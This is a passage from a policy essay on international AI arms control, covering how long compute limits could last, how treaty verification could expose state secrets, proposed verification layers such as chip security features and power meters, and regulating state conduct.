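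A treaty that works for only a few years may still be worth having. Finke recommends a five-year limit on compute, though he concedes that it would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their algorithms and data. The Washington Naval Treaty, which lasted until 1936, is a precedent. It limited ships' displacement and gun size as proxies for fighting power, much as FLOP is a proxy for AI capability.

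Whether five years is realistic depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would still need 3 × 10²⁴ after five years, three times the Scher limit. If it falls to a third each year, the model would need only 4 × 10²³, and the ban would have stopped covering it about ten months before the treaty ended. A higher limit would stop covering the model sooner. The delay would be useful only if governments also used it to learn something new, such as how to test whether a model is safe.

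The end of the treaty could also be dangerous. Finke points out that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last years preparing for it. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after five years would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, so the first models after the treaty might be far more capable than any before it. He would therefore raise the limit in steps.

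## Can inspectors check AI use without learning secrets?

A limit on compute requires some way to check what declared chips are doing, but the checks may reveal secrets. The same data centre can train a commercial model, answer customers' questions and analyse satellite pictures for an intelligence agency. To confirm that no training run there exceeded a treaty's threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what programs they run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

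The most valuable secret at an AI site is the file that holds a model's parameters. Anyone who copies that file has the model itself, unlike a spy who photographs a missile and must still build one.

### A forecast of failure

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. They expect AI to fall into the same "dead zone" as anti-satellite weapons, where negotiators could neither verify a ban from a distance nor accept close inspection. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones and that any signs of their purpose will lie deep in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings to tell them apart. They expect governments to refuse this access because AI will also be part of so many other military and commercial products.

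This forecast goes beyond their evidence because their data leave out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

A treaty could also avoid having to distinguish military from civilian AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps training compute for everyone, so inspectors have to establish how large a training run was, but not whom it served. Secrecy remains a problem because the cap also covers the armed forces' runs. If governments exempted those, inspectors would again have to tell military from civilian runs.

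Governments have sometimes accepted inspections despite fears of spying. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw a benefit, since inspections would show the Soviet government that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe think such inspections were tolerable because an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. By contrast, an inspector at an AI data centre might learn about much more than AI.

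The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 limited exposure differently. American and Soviet officials feared that inspectors would observe other weapons and factories, so the treaty ended inspections after a set period and left each side to rely on its own intelligence gathering. This suited a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, but it would suit AI less well because a data centre could start a forbidden training run the day after passing its last inspection.

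### Where civilian and military AI differ

AI may be easier to classify as civilian or military at some stages of its development than at others. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) rates how well an outsider could tell the two uses apart at each stage, from the inputs to the deployed system. Hickey works for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Hickey rates compute as the most promising of the three inputs to a model, but only "low/medium", with data rated low and algorithms very low. Chips and electricity use can show that somebody is training a large model, but not why. Battlefield chips often have to be more durable and secure than those in an office data centre, which gives inspectors a small clue to their purpose. But intelligence analysts and weapons researchers can use the same chips as a company.

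Inspectors can sometimes learn more about an AI system's purpose from its training data than from the compute it uses. The general text used in the first stage of training reveals little about a developer's intentions, but the specialised data used for further training, or fine-tuning, may reveal more. A dataset full of satellite images of missile launchers, for example, would strongly suggest a military use. But an inspector would have to see the images to know this, and they might be secret.

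Finished models become harder to classify as civilian or military as they become more general. Hickey suggests measuring how much military capability improves when civilian capability improves. If a 10% civilian gain brings nearly a 10% military gain, outsiders can no longer separate the two. In July 2024 he thought the ratio was low, because models were not reliable enough for many military tasks. Claude Mythos Preview showed this spring that his judgement no longer holds, at least for hacking.

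Only military hardware gets a high rating. A missile system is built for a narrow task, and other states can often watch its tests and deployment. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system. He writes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would not be very effective against Russian missiles. A general-purpose model might learn to track longer-range missiles too, but the interceptors still could not reach them.

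Hickey therefore considers limits on weapons platforms more viable than limits on models. This would also suit his employer, which sells models, but the conclusion follows from his ratings. An inspector could count armed drones, for example, but would find it much harder to confirm which model controls them, because the owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Limits on platforms would also not cover hacking, military planning and weapons research, which need no distinctive hardware.

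### When better monitoring means better spying

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, not a technical calculation. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

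Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects similar disputes over AI, even under a modest agreement in which the United States and China declared large training runs in advance and let each other proceed. Repeated short statements that a site was complying could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst could combine them with data on electricity use, hiring and chip deliveries to estimate when the laboratory's next model was due. AI would make such analysis easier, and a government would also have to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from stored records.

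He describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to share less, so its rival is less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite this uncertainty and demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make agreement less likely.

Daley offers little evidence that better monitoring instruments make agreement harder. The dispute over three or seven inspections shows only that governments disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. His own account of later test-ban work suggests that better instruments make agreement easier. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing monitoring methods, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of its ideas. Much of the information he worries about, such as satellite images and job advertisements,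 is available without a treaty. His warning matters most for records that a government would hand over only under an agreement.

As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability". A monitoring system should separate its finding about compliance from everything else it collects, and the inspected country should be able to check what information left the site. By contrast, the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues would pass everything it received or generated, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each country could then judge compliance for itself, but it would also receive anything sensitive the body learned about the other.

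### Six layers of verification

Missile inspectors solved a simpler version of this problem. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister, without seeing the missile's design. The paper argues that AI has no comparable physical measurement that could reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

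*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways, or "layers", to check how a country uses its chips. They are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would not necessarily detect a cluster of 16 chips.

| Layer | What it would check | What the other side could learn | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
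| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data behind a model or its answers | Only agreed results, unless somebody breaks the security | Commercial versions existed but were probably hackable |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips match the declared work | Samples of confidential traffic, unless guarded computers analyse them | Needed development; the strongest versions required redesigned hardware |
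| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips did more work than their owner declared | Patterns of activity at the site | Technical problems remained unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | What employees report, ideally within agreed limits | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | Answers to agreed questions, plus anything that slips out | Established in other treaties, with uncertain results |
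| National intelligence | Any violation that agencies can discover | Whatever the agencies can find | Already in use |

The technical layers would need computers that both countries trust to compare the evidence with the owner's declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster with two sets of guards. The inspecting country would supply and protect the chips, so that it could trust the results. The inspected country would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search people as they left. The cluster could take in models, code and data but release only a short result.

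The trusted computers would check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it and seeing whether they got nearly the same parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a procedure for companies that fine-tune models for clients. A protected area of a processor loads the saved state of part of the model, confirms that it matches the earlier record, repeats a block of training steps and returns only "pass" or "fail". Repeating the declared work would not expose a second, secret job on the same chips, so Baker and colleagues would also use power meters to estimate the chips' total work.

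Security features inside chips are the most developed of the technical layers. Confidential computing, for example, lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's share. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used some of these features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

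The partners in that pilot wanted it to work, whereas treaty inspections would have to work even with a government that might be trying to cheat. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial security features and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

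The three layers that rely on people were available sooner. Developing a frontier model has taken hundreds of people, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models in 2024. A government hiding a violation would have to keep everyone who knew about it quiet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors already have the right to interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees, and would need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

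### Releasing only the answer

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more optimistic than Daley and argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. Much of this year's technical work consists of designs, and the measurements so far cover narrow tasks.

One of the more complete designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes attaching simple devices to a data centre's cables to record what goes in and out of its AI servers. The owner keeps the records, and the inspecting country receives only a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the data. The code does not reveal the record, but it would no longer match if the owner later changed the record.

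The inspecting country can then pick records at random. The owner enters them into a sealed computer system, which checks them against the hashes, reruns the work and releases an answer in an agreed format. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each can use its own to repeat the important calculations.

Random checks can be powerful even if inspectors see very little. Suppose a site runs a million jobs a day, one in a thousand breaks the rules, and the system checks 5,000. The chance of catching at least one violation is

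1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If only ten of the million jobs break the rules, the chance of detection falls to about 5% a day. Someone who cheated this way every day would still have a 95% chance of being caught within two months. These figures assume that the devices record every job and that the sealed system always recognises a violation. Cankaya also warns that a faulty component could cause a mismatch, so the two countries would need an agreed way to investigate mismatches before accusing each other of cheating.

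*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a more detailed but schematic design for a possible recording device. Power meters have had more testing. Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) suggest that power readings alone leave considerable room for hidden work, and that further checks and assumptions could cut the worst-case estimate of that work by about 70%.

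Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle reveal even less. They prove mathematically that a statement is true, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer, without disclosing the model. Researchers have demonstrated them for small models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that for frontier models the extra computation is still orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use, and that none of the four vendors it examined offers them.

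Even these proofs reveal some information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for commercial AI services, lists what an observer would still learn, including the timing of each answer, the number of tokens in it and when the operator updated the model. Companies already give customers much of this information. A military operator might be less willing to share it with a rival, and the dates of updates are the kind of pattern Daley expects analysts to exploit. The design omits a running count of all requests, which would have shown how busy the service was.

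If developers disclose less, inspectors may also be able to check fewer claims. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-resistant record of a training run. If the developer shares both the model and its training data, others can test whether it secretly added data and whether it left out data it claimed to have used. If it shares only the finished model, they can test only for secret additions.

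Daley cites a recent study that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he adds that the study does not show that a whole treaty system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. These methods are therefore more promising for specific questions, such as whether a declared run stayed below a threshold, than for open-ended ones, such as whether a country is using AI for military purposes.

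### Regulating conduct instead

Governments could avoid some of these inspections by regulating what states do with AI rather than which models they own. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this approach for technologies in the dead zone. Other states would observe the effects of an action without needing to know how the technology works. However, they could respond only after the damage was done.

Several rules for the commons already work this way. The Antarctic Treaty bans military manoeuvres and nuclear explosions, both of which outsiders can detect without examining anyone's technology. The Outer Space Treaty makes states liable for damage their space objects cause, however they built them. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The liability rule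 helped pay for the clean-up but had not stopped the Soviet Union from putting the reactor in orbit.

More recently, some governments have tried to regulate conduct in space where they failed to ban a capability. The United States pledged in April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and other countries made similar pledges. Such a test produces debris that other states can track, so nobody has to inspect a satellite to detect a violation. However, the pledges allow states to keep the missiles. Russia and China also voted later that year against a UN resolution that called for similar commitments.

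For AI, this approach works best when outsiders can see the act and trace it to a state, and when the harm can be repaired. A ban on attacking hospitals' computers would cover attacks that use AI without requiring access to any model, but Hickey notes that attackers can often hide their identity and motives. Compensation would be little use after somebody released a pathogen designed with an AI model.

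Some conduct is as hard to observe as capability. The United States says it agreed with China in November that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. An outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person approved it. An inspector would need records from the attacking country's command system, which are probably even more secret than a data centre's.

Publishing the parameters of a dangerous model is easier to regulate, because it is visible to everyone and usually happens before any harm. Governments could punish the developer without inspecting its data centres. They could not recall the copies, so the rule would have to deter publication.
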